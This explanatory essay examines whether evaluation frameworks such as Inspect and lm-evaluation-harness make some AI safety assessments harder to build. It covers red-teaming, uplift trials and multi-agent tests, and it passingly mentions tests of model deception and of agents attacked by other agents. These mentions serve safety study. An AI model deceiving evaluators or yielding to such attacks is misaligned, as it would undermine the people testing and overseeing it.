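# Do standard evaluation frameworks make some AI safety assessments harder to build?

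## How evaluation frameworks work and what they assume

An evaluation framework is shared software that runs tests on AI models, records what happened and computes scores. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes use frameworks to find out, for example, whether a model answers factual questions correctly, writes working code, breaks into a practice computer system or refuses a dangerous request. Without a framework, each team writes its own scripts, and small differences between scripts change the results. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, reports that papers scored the same models on the same benchmarks in different ways, so others often could not reproduce claims about which model performed best.

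In most frameworks, somebody writes a list of test items, the software has a model attempt each one, and a grading step marks the attempts. This suits an academic benchmark well, but some assessments that matter for AI safety look quite different, such as an experiment with human volunteers or a long attempt to break a model's safeguards. Whether the common frameworks make those assessments harder to build depends on the assumptions built into the software and on what "harder" means.

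Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework whose makers had safety testing in mind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released it in May 2024 and now develops it with the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Husain (2025) reports in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that Inspect's creator, the software developer JJ Allaire, gave reproducibility as the main motive, especially for large evaluations of the most capable models.

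### What the software does for its users

Every company that sells access to a model has its own programming interface. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, handles the differences, so a user can test another model by changing one name on the command line, without changing the test. The front page of its documentation lists more than 20 model providers, support for open models on the user's own hardware, and over 200 ready-made evaluations.

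A benchmark can have thousands of items, and each item in an elaborate one may take a model many minutes. Inspect therefore runs a test's items in parallel by default. It calls each item a sample, which is usually an input with a target answer or grading guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Parallelism* describes the limits users can adjust on simultaneous model calls, isolated environments and helper processes.

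Long runs can fail for mundane reasons, such as a dropped connection or a provider rejecting requests. By default, an error in any one sample stops the whole evaluation, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* explains how to retry the sample instead, or continue unless more than a set share of samples, such as 10%, fail. A user can also restart a failed run later without losing the samples that had already finished.

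Other runs would never end on their own. A model with command-line access may keep working on a problem it cannot solve, or start a program that hangs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* describes per-sample caps on elapsed time, working time (which excludes waiting), messages, model calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost in dollars.

Few people would want to run a model's commands directly on their own computer, so Inspect can run them in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. Each sample gets its own sandbox, so files left by one attempt cannot affect another. However, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, the code of the test's tools still runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work that this code passes to the sandbox runs inside it.

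Each run of a test produces a log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log records the test, the model, the steps that made up an attempt, the overall results, the token count, and every sample with its input, output, target and score. A reviewer who later finds a grading mistake can correct the score, and the log keeps the old value beside the new one, with the reviewer's name and reason. For safety work, this record may be worth as much as the score, because a sceptical reader can open a single attempt and see what the model did.

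### One Inspect task, line by line

Inspect runs tasks, each of which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of samples, the solver is code that produces an attempt at each one, and the scorer is code that grades the attempt. The institute's introductory example runs SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, in about a dozen lines of Python.

It opens with `@task`, which registers the function below it so that the command line can find the test by name. The function returns a `Task` with three arguments. The first, `dataset=hf_dataset(...)`, loads the questions from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. Inside that call, a `FieldSpec` maps the dataset's `problem` column to each sample's input and its `answer` column to the target. The second argument, `solver=generate()`, sends the input to the model and collects the reply. The third,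 `scorer=model_graded_qa()`, has a model judge the reply against the target, because a correct answer can take many forms and a plain text comparison would miss some of them. To run the test, a user types `inspect eval simpleqa.py --model` followed by the name of a model. Inspect then runs the evaluation, making the model calls in parallel and writing the log.

The grader is also a model and can make mistakes. In a related example that tests security advice, the model being tested grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader, so it is worth checking that setting before interpreting a score from such a test.

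Most of the flexibility is in the solver, a function that receives the state of an attempt (the conversation so far and the latest output) and returns a changed state. In the source code published by the UK AI Security Institute, the body of `generate()` is a single call to the model. A slightly more complex solver puts `system_message()` before that call, so that the model first reads an instruction about its role. Evaluation authors can also write their own solvers. One tutorial example asks for the capital of Australia and allows the model to reply `NEED_HINT`. The solver looks for that reply, adds a hint to the conversation and calls the model again, so the course of even this short exchange depends on the model.

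An agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools over many steps, is also used as a solver. In the institute's capture-the-flag example, the model has to find a hidden string of text, called the flag, on a practice machine. The solver is `react()`, a built-in loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool such as a command line, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer. The example allows three submissions. Its dataset is a file of challenges, its scorer checks whether the flag appears in the answer, and one extra line requests a sandbox. A separate package offers complete coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, as solvers. The agent runs inside the sandbox, and Inspect connects it to whichever model the user wants to test.

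So the three-part structure puts few limits on the solver, which can hold a long conversation, call other models or run a whole agent. The structure only requires that a sample goes in and a scored attempt comes out. Of the sample fields listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets*, only the input is mandatory.

### A narrower design: lm-evaluation-harness

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, an older framework for running benchmarks on language models. A task is mostly a configuration file that names a dataset, gives a template for turning each row into a prompt, and identifies the right answer. The harness converts each row into one or more requests to the model. The task's author picks the type of request from the four currently listed in EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*.

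| Output type | What the harness requests | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| `multiple_choice` | The log-probability of each answer option, given the question | One number per option |
| `loglikelihood` | The log-probability of one given continuation of a text | One number |
| `loglikelihood_rolling` | The log-probability of an entire text | One number |
| `generate_until` | New text, up to a stopping point | A piece of text |

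A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. In a multiple-choice test, the harness computes the log-probability of each option and counts the option with the highest one as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write anything. Comparing models this way is repeatable, takes little compute, and works even on models that haven't been trained for conversation.

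None of the four request types lets a model act, observe the consequence and act again. According to EleutherAI, the harness's `fewshot_as_multiturn` setting only controls whether worked examples reach the model as a back-and-forth conversation or as one long message. The whole conversation exists before the model replies. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes in version 0.4.12, from May 2026, which include new ways to load and run models, several new benchmarks and a reworked task loader, but no agent or multi-turn test type.

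A determined user could probably still evaluate an agent with the harness by writing a custom model backend, which the harness accepts. The backend would take a prompt, run an entire agent loop internally and return the last message as the generated text, which the harness would grade as usual. But the harness would record only one request and one reply, and the user would have to build the sandbox, the limits and the record of tool calls separately.

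Evaluation frameworks differ in the kinds of tests they are designed for. Ai2's newer workbench, olmo-eval, treats agent and multi-turn tests as a first-class use case. A fair criticism of lm-evaluation-harness may therefore not apply to other frameworks.

### What the standard pattern assumes

Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness differ greatly in what they allow during an attempt, but they share most of their assumptions about the rest of the evaluation. Inspect's documentation shows where each of these assumptions comes in.

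1. The author fixes the items in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sample Sources* calls the dataset "normally static", and a task runs exactly the samples in it, although Inspect also has an option to generate samples during a run.
2. Each item is independent of the others. Inspect can run samples side by side, or repeat one that failed and keep the rest, because no sample needs to know how another turned out.
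3. One model is under test. A user can run the same task on several models, but each gets its own evaluation. Other models may take part as graders, for instance, and the score still belongs to the named model.
4. Each attempt ends and receives a score. When a sample hits a limit, Inspect grades whatever output exists at that point, nearly always as incorrect. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, empty replies and refusals also count as zero and stay in the denominator.
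5. The average is the result. Scorers typically report accuracy and its standard error, and the log viewer lists a single headline number for each run. A user may repeat every sample several times to average out chance. Each repetition is an epoch, and by default Inspect takes the mean over a sample's epochs before it computes the accuracy.

Users can override many of these defaults. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* offers several replacements for the mean over epochs, including the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the probability that all *k* do. Still, frameworks are convenient largely because of their defaults. The SimpleQA test, for example, is short because its author had no reason to change any of them.

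### The error on a pass rate

An average over test items needs a margin of error. Suppose that every item scores 1 or 0, and that the model would pass a share *p* of all the questions that the test stands for. The result on one randomly drawn question then has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If the test has *n* questions and the draws are independent, the variance of the average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

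SE = sqrt(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *n* = 1,000 questions and *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±3 points. With 20 questions, the standard error is 11 points.

Results on different questions are independent less often than one might expect. Suppose 1,000 questions come in groups of ten, each group about a single passage of text, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The 1,000 questions then carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. Inspect can compute clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation, but the evaluation's developer has to request them and specify the groups.

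Running more epochs does not solve the problem. Ten epochs of 100 questions give 1,000 scores, but all from the same 100 questions. Repeating the questions averages out randomness in the model's replies, but not the chance involved in which questions the author picked.

The formula also breaks down when *p* is near zero, as it is in much safety testing. If a model misbehaves in none of 20 attempts, the estimates of *p* and its standard error are both zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For pass/fail scores, the UK AI Security Institute recommends the Wilson interval, which stays reliable for small samples and extreme proportions. In this example, the 95% Wilson interval runs from zero to about 16%.

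### Five kinds of assessment

Several kinds of safety assessment fit poorly with one or more of these assumptions. A human uplift trial, for example, compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. It measures people's performance, and the model is part of the treatment.

Red-teaming is a search for ways to make a system fail or misbehave. In a long campaign, each attempt builds on what earlier ones revealed, so nobody can list all the test items beforehand.

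A white-box audit reads or alters a model's internal state as well as its outputs. It needs access to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. A test that only exchanges messages with the model does not access them.

Multi-agent tests put several models into one setting, where they may cooperate, bargain or deceive one another, and it is not obvious whose score to report. Open-ended environments raise a related difficulty, since an attempt may have no natural end.

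Some tests also need their own machines. For example, a simulated company network with many computers for a model to attack needs much more than one container on a laptop.

### Four meanings of "handled poorly"

Somebody who says that a framework handles one of these assessments poorly may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

The strongest claim is that a framework cannot express the test. This is nearly true of agent tests in lm-evaluation-harness, whose four request types have no place for a tool call and its result. The claim is harder to defend for Inspect, because a solver can contain any Python code and a single working example would refute the claim.

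A test may also run in the framework but lose some of the framework's services. As a minor example, Inspect's limit on working time does not count commands that a sandboxed coding agent runs on its own while the sample is also waiting for something, such as a person's approval. The total can then be too low and the sample can run far past its limit, so the UK AI Security Institute tells users to always set a plain time limit as well. Inspect can restart a failed run only if the task is registered with `@task`, because it cannot otherwise reconstruct the test.

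Or the test may simply take much more code. According to Husain, people use Inspect either at a higher level, by assembling ready-made blocks, or at a lower level, by hand-writing the loop that adds messages, calls the model and carries out its tool calls. How much the extra work counts against the framework depends on what it is compared with. A team that builds the same test without any framework has to write both that loop and the logging.

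The last possibility is the hardest to notice because the test runs and the log looks normal, but the reported number is misleading. For example, in a test of whether a model knows how to carry out a dangerous procedure, Inspect scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that knows the procedure but declines to explain it gets 0%, and so does a model that knows nothing, although only the first becomes dangerous if somebody removes its safeguards. A scorer can attach a separate label to refusals, but the default averaging over epochs turns that label into an ordinary zero before Inspect computes the accuracy. An author can keep the labels, but one who doesn't know about this default will report refusals as low capability without realizing it.

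## Three views of where the difficulty lies

Those four complaints each concern a single test, but frameworks may also affect which assessments people build. There are three broad views on this. On the steering view, a framework makes the assessments that match its assumptions so easy to build that teams neglect the rest. On the flexibility view, a framework such as Inspect can run almost anything, and teams can spend the time it saves on unusual work. On the resources view, the software hardly matters, because shortages of skilled staff, model access, volunteers and machines limit teams before the software does.

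### The steering view

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A framework cuts the cost of assessments that match its assumptions much more than it cuts the cost of others.
2. Teams have limited time and choose what to build partly by what it costs.
3. Some of the assessments that match poorly would reveal risks that further standard tests would miss.
4. Therefore, teams that share a framework will build too few of the assessments that match poorly.

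The premises don't include the claim that any assessment became harder to build. A framework could make every assessment easier to build and still change what people build, because a team has to weigh each assessment against whatever else it could do with the time.

Suppose, for example, that a question-answering benchmark and a trial with human volunteers each take a team eight weeks, and that a framework cuts the benchmark to one week and the trial to seven. A team with 24 weeks can choose any row of this table.

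| Trials | Benchmarks without the framework | Benchmarks with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 24 |
| 1 | 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The team is better off with the framework in every row, but each trial now requires seven benchmarks instead of one.

Whether the team changes its plans depends on how much it values a trial. If it values one trial as much as three benchmarks, its best plan without the framework is three trials, worth nine benchmarks. With the framework, it could run either three trials and three benchmarks, together worth 12 benchmarks, or 24 benchmarks and no trials, so it stops running trials. The same happens at any value between one and seven benchmarks per trial. Above seven, the team keeps running trials.

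This calculation assumes that the 24th benchmark is as useful as the first, which is doubtful. If the team has a use for only three benchmarks, its best plan is three trials and three benchmarks, and the framework has displaced nothing. Economists distinguish a substitution effect, where people buy more of whatever became relatively cheap, from an income effect, where they can afford more of everything. We can't tell from costs alone which effect is larger. So the steering view also needs a reason why teams would keep adding standard tests after learning most of what they can from the first few.

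One real comparison shows that a framework can reduce the work of building a safety test while increasing it relative to other tests. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) rewrote two benchmarks in their own evaluation library and counted the lines of code. τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, shrank from 8,804 lines to 3,793. ConVerse, which tests whether an agent resists attacks from another agent it is talking to, shrank from 2,098 lines to 1,354. ConVerse therefore went from 24% of the length of τ²-bench to 36%, because its original code was already well organised and the library had less to replace. Lines of code are only a rough guide to weeks of work.

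### Where the argument comes from

People were making this kind of argument about other research tools well before Inspect existed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One example is LISP and Prolog, programming languages that AI researchers long favoured. Both handled logical expressions well but were clumsy for neural networks. Researchers could still work on neural networks, but the languages made that work harder for reasons unrelated to the merit of the idea.

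*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), a forerunner of the essay, similarly argues that engineers gradually made new research ideas harder to explore by continuing to improve the performance of machine learning's underlying software on five-year-old benchmarks.

The analogy between specialised chips and evaluation frameworks is imperfect. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue unusual ideas, and a researcher who has one can't easily make a different chip. An evaluation author who dislikes Inspect can write an ordinary Python script as easily as before Inspect existed. The steering view therefore has to rest on how much effort some assessments take relative to others.

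In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked 55 models on different subsets of SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. The choice of tasks therefore strongly affects which methods look good. Researchers are formally free to choose, but reviewers ask why a paper leaves out the well-known benchmark, and over time people drift towards safe options. Dehghani and colleagues found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models reported results on GLUE, an earlier suite of the same kind. They list inconvenient or tedious setups among the reasons other benchmarks fizzle out.

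A team might keep adding standard tests because its readers expect them. However, the pressure Dehghani and colleagues describe comes from reviewers and leaderboards, and it would exist without shared software. It may also be weaker in safety testing, where a government institute answers to officials who want to know about a particular danger and may not care about a leaderboard.

### What critics of the frameworks have argued

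At least two groups have criticised Inspect by name while presenting their own systems. Emde and colleagues write that Inspect's solver "has no notion of multiple cooperating agents", which makes it hard to record separately what each agent did. Yet in their own comparison table, they give Inspect full marks on three of eight criteria and partial support on the other five, including multi-agent testing. The UK AI Security Institute also advertises building blocks for multi-agent tests in its current documentation.

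Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Safactory* (2026) sorts evaluation software into five levels, from static questions to tests that evolve with the model. It puts lm-evaluation-harness on the lowest level, where fixed, single-instance tasks limit what a test can cover, and Inspect on the fourth, among systems that let agents act in working environments. *Safactory* argues that fourth-level systems still use fixed tasks as their basic unit, cannot disturb the environment during an attempt, and treat safety as a secondary metric. The last criticism doesn't fit Inspect well, since a government body built it for safety testing. The second is also too strong, because an Inspect solver can run commands in the sandbox between the model's turns. However, test developers would have to write that code themselves, whereas *Safactory* offers it as a feature.

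Both groups complain about missing features, but neither makes the steering view's claim that Inspect has drawn effort away from other kinds of assessment.

Some broader criticisms come closer to that claim, though they don't mention Inspect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that even realistic simulations restrict interactions, permissions and social context to what a fixed protocol can specify and score. That is fair, but it applies to almost any repeatable measurement, including one a team codes from scratch. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes a field much like the one we would expect if the steering view were right. In its account, developers report how a model does alone on static tests, although what a malicious person could do with its help matters more. But it criticises the choice of measurement without tracing that choice to software.

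Some evidence also counts against the strongest form of the steering view, which holds that a fixed list of test items keeps evaluation static. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) compares earlier and later benchmark proposals and finds that more of the later ones have models act and interact. The increase remains even if up to 5% of the study's labels are wrong. Fixed lists are also compatible with interaction. For instance, Asuka-Bench has 50 set web-development tasks, but a coding agent can revise its work after feedback from a browser-based check.

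A weaker form of the view could still be true. Frameworks such as Inspect made agent tests easier to build too, so people may simply have built what had become easier. A survey of benchmark proposals is also weak evidence about whether anybody neglected volunteer trials or audits of model internals, since few of those would be proposed as benchmarks.

### The flexibility view

Inspect's makers base their case on the solver, because it can contain any Python code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* says, "Anything you can imagine is possible". For example, a solver can score an attempt halfway through and use the result to decide whether to continue or end the attempt early. If grading is hard to separate from the attempt, the solver can also assign the score.

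The other argument for standard frameworks is that they save time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that all evaluation teams face the same problems, such as running tests at scale and building secure sandboxes, and should solve them once, together. A common format also helps teams exchange tests, which Apollo had found painful when its partners used different software. Apollo expected Inspect to provide features that would have taken it months to build, including tools for tests that look inside a model. With shared software, everyone could "focus more on research and less on infrastructure." This corresponds to the bottom row of the invented example, where the team still runs its three trials and also gets three benchmarks.

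Other projects lend this some support. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) runs on a shared harness that accepts any agent with a minimal Python interface, on a local computer, in a container or on a cloud machine. It reports that the harness drastically reduces evaluation time. *READY or Not* (2026) addresses a question that Inspect leaves open: how much human oversight an AI agent needs once a company deploys it. It puts its statistical method in a separate layer instead of building a competing framework, and its reference version runs on Inspect.

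The fact that a solver can contain any program is weak evidence of Inspect's flexibility, because a custom backend in lm-evaluation-harness can too, and that framework is still poorly suited to agent tests. A fairer measure is how many of the framework's services an unusual test can still use. Inspect's documentation suggests some limits. A solver's state is built around a single conversation, so a test with five agents or 30 volunteers has to fit its records into that form or keep them elsewhere. A solver that starts other programs or calls outside services also has to follow Inspect's rules for parallel work, which the UK AI Security Institute considers critical for authors to understand.

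Apollo Research acknowledged that a general framework is more complex than a narrow one, that its maintainers may have other priorities, and that in the worst case a disagreement about design could prevent or seriously slow the development of new tests. Apollo judged these risks worth taking. But its main expertise is running agent tests at scale, work that Inspect suits well, so its judgment is weaker evidence about a trial with volunteers.

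Apollo also hoped that Inspect would become the default standard for sharing tests. This would help teams whose tests fit the format, but it could also strengthen the steering view, because an assessment that can't be written as an Inspect task would be harder to share with partners who expect one.

A more neutral framework would have its own drawbacks. Emde and colleagues assume only that their library can run an agent and retrieve its messages, since any further assumption would exclude some agents. They accept that this leaves users with more to set up at the start. Much of a framework's convenience comes from its assumptions, so it is hard to remove assumptions without losing some convenience.

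### The resources view

Someone who holds the resources view can accept that frameworks fit some assessments badly and still think this matters little, because a framework would do little about shortages of staff and time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published lessons from a randomised trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory. It says the main barrier to more such trials is talent, especially people who are excellent at operations, and that money is less of a barrier than one might assume. Staff have to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Trials with experts would be harder still, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define. Time is also limited, since companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to a planned release, and a rigorous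 trial can take many weeks.

Even tests that fit Inspect perfectly take a lot of work beyond writing the code. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, report on eight months of maintaining more than 70 Inspect evaluations from outside contributors. They had to organise the contributors into cohorts, work out how many times to repeat each test, and check that results were reproducible.

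The resources view can be overstated too. Skilled engineers are among the scarce resources, and a framework that saves their time eases that shortage. Some of the remaining work is also software that the framework doesn't provide. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute says in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that large-scale evaluation needs complex infrastructure around Inspect, and that most teams develop this infrastructure from scratch.

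The resources view and the steering view can both be true. In the invented example, the trial still takes seven weeks with the framework. Suppose that recruiting and supervising volunteers takes six of them. Even a perfect framework could save only one more week, and the team could still build six benchmarks in the time one trial takes. Quick benchmarks would have displaced trials, but redesigning the framework would do almost nothing to bring trials back. Hiring people who can run trials would help much more.

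On the other hand, the people who recruit volunteers may not be the people who write benchmarks. The 24 weeks are then two separate blocks of time, and making benchmarks quicker to build takes no time away from trials, so premise 2 of the steering argument fails, at least within a single team. A funder deciding how much to give each group could still respond to the difference in cost.

### Questions that divide the views

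It makes sense to ask the same four questions about each kind of assessment, because the answers may well differ between a volunteer trial and a test on a simulated network.

The first is what a team has to write outside the framework. A few hundred lines for an unusual scoring method would fit the flexibility view. If the team has to write the core of the assessment separately and uses Inspect only to start it, the flexibility view is true in a much less interesting sense. Here too, the fair comparison is with building the same assessment without a framework.

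It also matters which of the framework's services the assessment loses. A test might run inside a solver but have no usable limits, no way to restart after a failure, or a log that omits most of what happened. For safety work, an incomplete log could be the most serious of these problems.

Another possibility is that the remaining work isn't software at all. One way to check is to estimate how many weeks of work would be left if all the code were already written. If that is nearly all of the original total, better extension points won't help much, whatever the framework's faults.

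When an assessment fits a framework badly, a team may extend the framework, as *READY or Not* does, work around it with its own software, as Emde and colleagues did, or drop the assessment. The steering view depends heavily on how often teams drop assessments, which is the hardest outcome to observe because a team that abandons an idea during planning rarely publishes anything about it. Hooker faced the same problem with research ideas that lost the hardware lottery, because it is hard to model what would have happened otherwise. A count of published extensions will therefore tend to make frameworks look more adaptable than they are.

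## Human uplift trials

METR notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. It remained unclear whether access to such a model would let a beginner do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Human uplift trials address this kind of question, usually by randomly assigning access to AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The paper describes each stage of the work and most of the software involved, so it shows fairly clearly where an evaluation framework could have helped.

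### The steps of a trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience when nobody is there to teach them. They used five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants were given the goal of each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

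The team advertised for participants at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston. Volunteers had to be adults, be free for all 39 four-hour sessions and have at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An ethics board approved the plan, and everyone gave written consent and completed safety training. Everyone also took a four-hour course on using AI before the team formed the groups, so differences in AI training could not explain differences in results.

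An independent statistician then used a program that drew on a public source of random numbers to assign people to groups, so outsiders can check that nobody picked the groups by hand. The AI group had 77 people and the internet-only group had 76.

Ideally, everyone in the AI group would use the same model version throughout. Hong and colleagues instead let participants use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August 2025. METR counts four new frontier models launched during the trial. The comparison between groups is still fair, since everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, but nobody can attribute the result to a particular model.

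Keeping the internet-only group from using AI took considerable effort. The team handed out laptops that blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. Monitoring software recorded which applications and websites people used. In exit surveys, four of the 76 internet-only participants still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

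Two couriers collected the participants' samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the staff who tested them did not know who had used AI. The team also registered its analysis plan before learning which group each person was in.

| Step | What the biology trial used | What Inspect could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Question and tasks | Expert advice and pilot runs | Nothing for physical tasks |
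| Recruitment | Advertisements and screening | Nothing |
| Ethics approval | An external review board | Nothing |
| Random assignment | A program in R, and REDCap | The assignment itself, with a little custom code |
| Fixed model version | No fixed version | A record of the model and settings behind each reply |
| Outside AI use | Firewalls, study laptops and monitoring software | Control inside its own sandbox only |
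| Outcome measurement | Laboratory instruments and blinded staff | Grading of text, files and computer tasks |
| Analysis | R | Averages and standard errors for each group, but the comparison needs other code |

Very little of this work requires new software. REDCap, which stored the group assignments and results, is a standard system for clinical research, and R is a general statistics language. Inspect would have been of little use in this trial, except perhaps to keep a uniform record of participants' conversations with the models.

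### A person in the model's place

Inspect has one feature for human participants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Human Agent* explains how a person can attempt a test written for a model. The user runs the task as usual but names `human_cli` as the solver. Inspect sets up the sample's sandbox and shows the person the task description and login instructions. The person works in a Linux terminal, can stop the clock for a break, and submits an answer with `task submit`. Inspect records the terminal session by default and grades the answer with the same scorer it would use for a model.

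This is a good way to get a human baseline, a measure of how well people do without the model. Because the samples, sandbox and scorer are the same, a difference between the person's score and the model's is unlikely to come from the test setup. The feature only suits tasks that a person can solve with the tools of a Linux machine, plus a web browser if necessary. The sample's input must also contain the full instructions, so the institute had to modify one hacking test whose default solver had been adding part of them.

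However, a human baseline compares a person to a model, whereas an uplift trial compares people who have a model to people who don't. The human agent does not assign people to groups or give them a model to consult. For a trial on computer security, a team could add both without enormous effort by installing a chat program in the sandboxes of half the participants and storing each person's group with their samples. Inspect would still supply the practice machines, the grading and the logs, which are a substantial part of the work.

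The team would have to be careful with features designed for testing models. Inspect can retry a failed sample or run several epochs, which works for a model because it starts each attempt with no memory of the last one. A person remembers the task, so a retry after a crash gives them a second look at it. The team would also have to cluster the standard errors by person, because if 20 volunteers each attempt ten challenges, the ten results from each volunteer are not independent.

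### What the biology trial found

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 2% to 13% for the AI group and about 3% to 14% for the internet-only group. Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's at 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

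Results on individual tasks look somewhat better for AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and the clearest difference was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%. If AI made no difference, chance would produce an advantage at least that large about 6% of the time (p = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may differ between the two groups.

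The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a person who gets stuck early in a task also misses all its later steps. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks produced an estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had succeeded. Mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little, but we can't determine from the trial whether they helped anyone finish.

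The records of participants' activity also show that the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A test of the models alone might have caught the wrong sequences, but it would have missed the other findings.

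Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had equipment and materials ready for them, which made the tasks easier than they would be in real life. But a determined person could spend longer learning to use the models, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

### How many people a trial needs

The trial's main weakness is that it was too small given how rarely people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high.

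We can work out what a trial of this size could have detected. The uncertainty in a difference between two groups combines the uncertainty in both. With *n* people in each group and true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a trial has an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual two-sided 5% threshold when

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1.96 + 0.84) × sqrt((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *n* = 76 and *p*₁ = 6%, the two sides are equal when *p*₂ is about 21%. A trial of this size could detect an effect reliably only if AI raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points, to three and a half times its original level. The team used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and lowers the figure to about 13 points.

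Smaller effects could still matter a great deal, but detecting them takes larger trials. If AI doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. More than 700 beginners would need laboratory space, materials and supervision. No improvement to an evaluation framework would reduce that number, though a team can reduce it by choosing easier tasks or counting partial progress.

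### Detailed observation or larger samples

Some researchers think uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert a gene into bacteria and produce a protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1.

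On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the other group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the other. With five people per group, even a one-sided test can't reach the 5% significance threshold unless the groups differ by at least four successes. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the results don't show how people would do without that help.

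Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would rather record in detail how people use AI at each step, and treat observers' notes as a main result. For example, volunteers in an early version of the study used a ChatGPT model with vision and voice, which repeatedly instructed them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A success rate would not have revealed this problem. The researchers think the observation could also suggest a safeguard, such as having models refuse to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment.

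*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of statistical evidence. The first of its 33 guidelines recommends requiring p < 0.005 before treating a new claim about AI's effects as well supported. Others recommend that researchers choose a sample size to match that threshold, register their plans in advance, keep the model version fixed and track who actually used AI. The paper also recommends chat logs, screen recordings and interviews for understanding why an effect occurred, but not as a substitute for an adequate sample.

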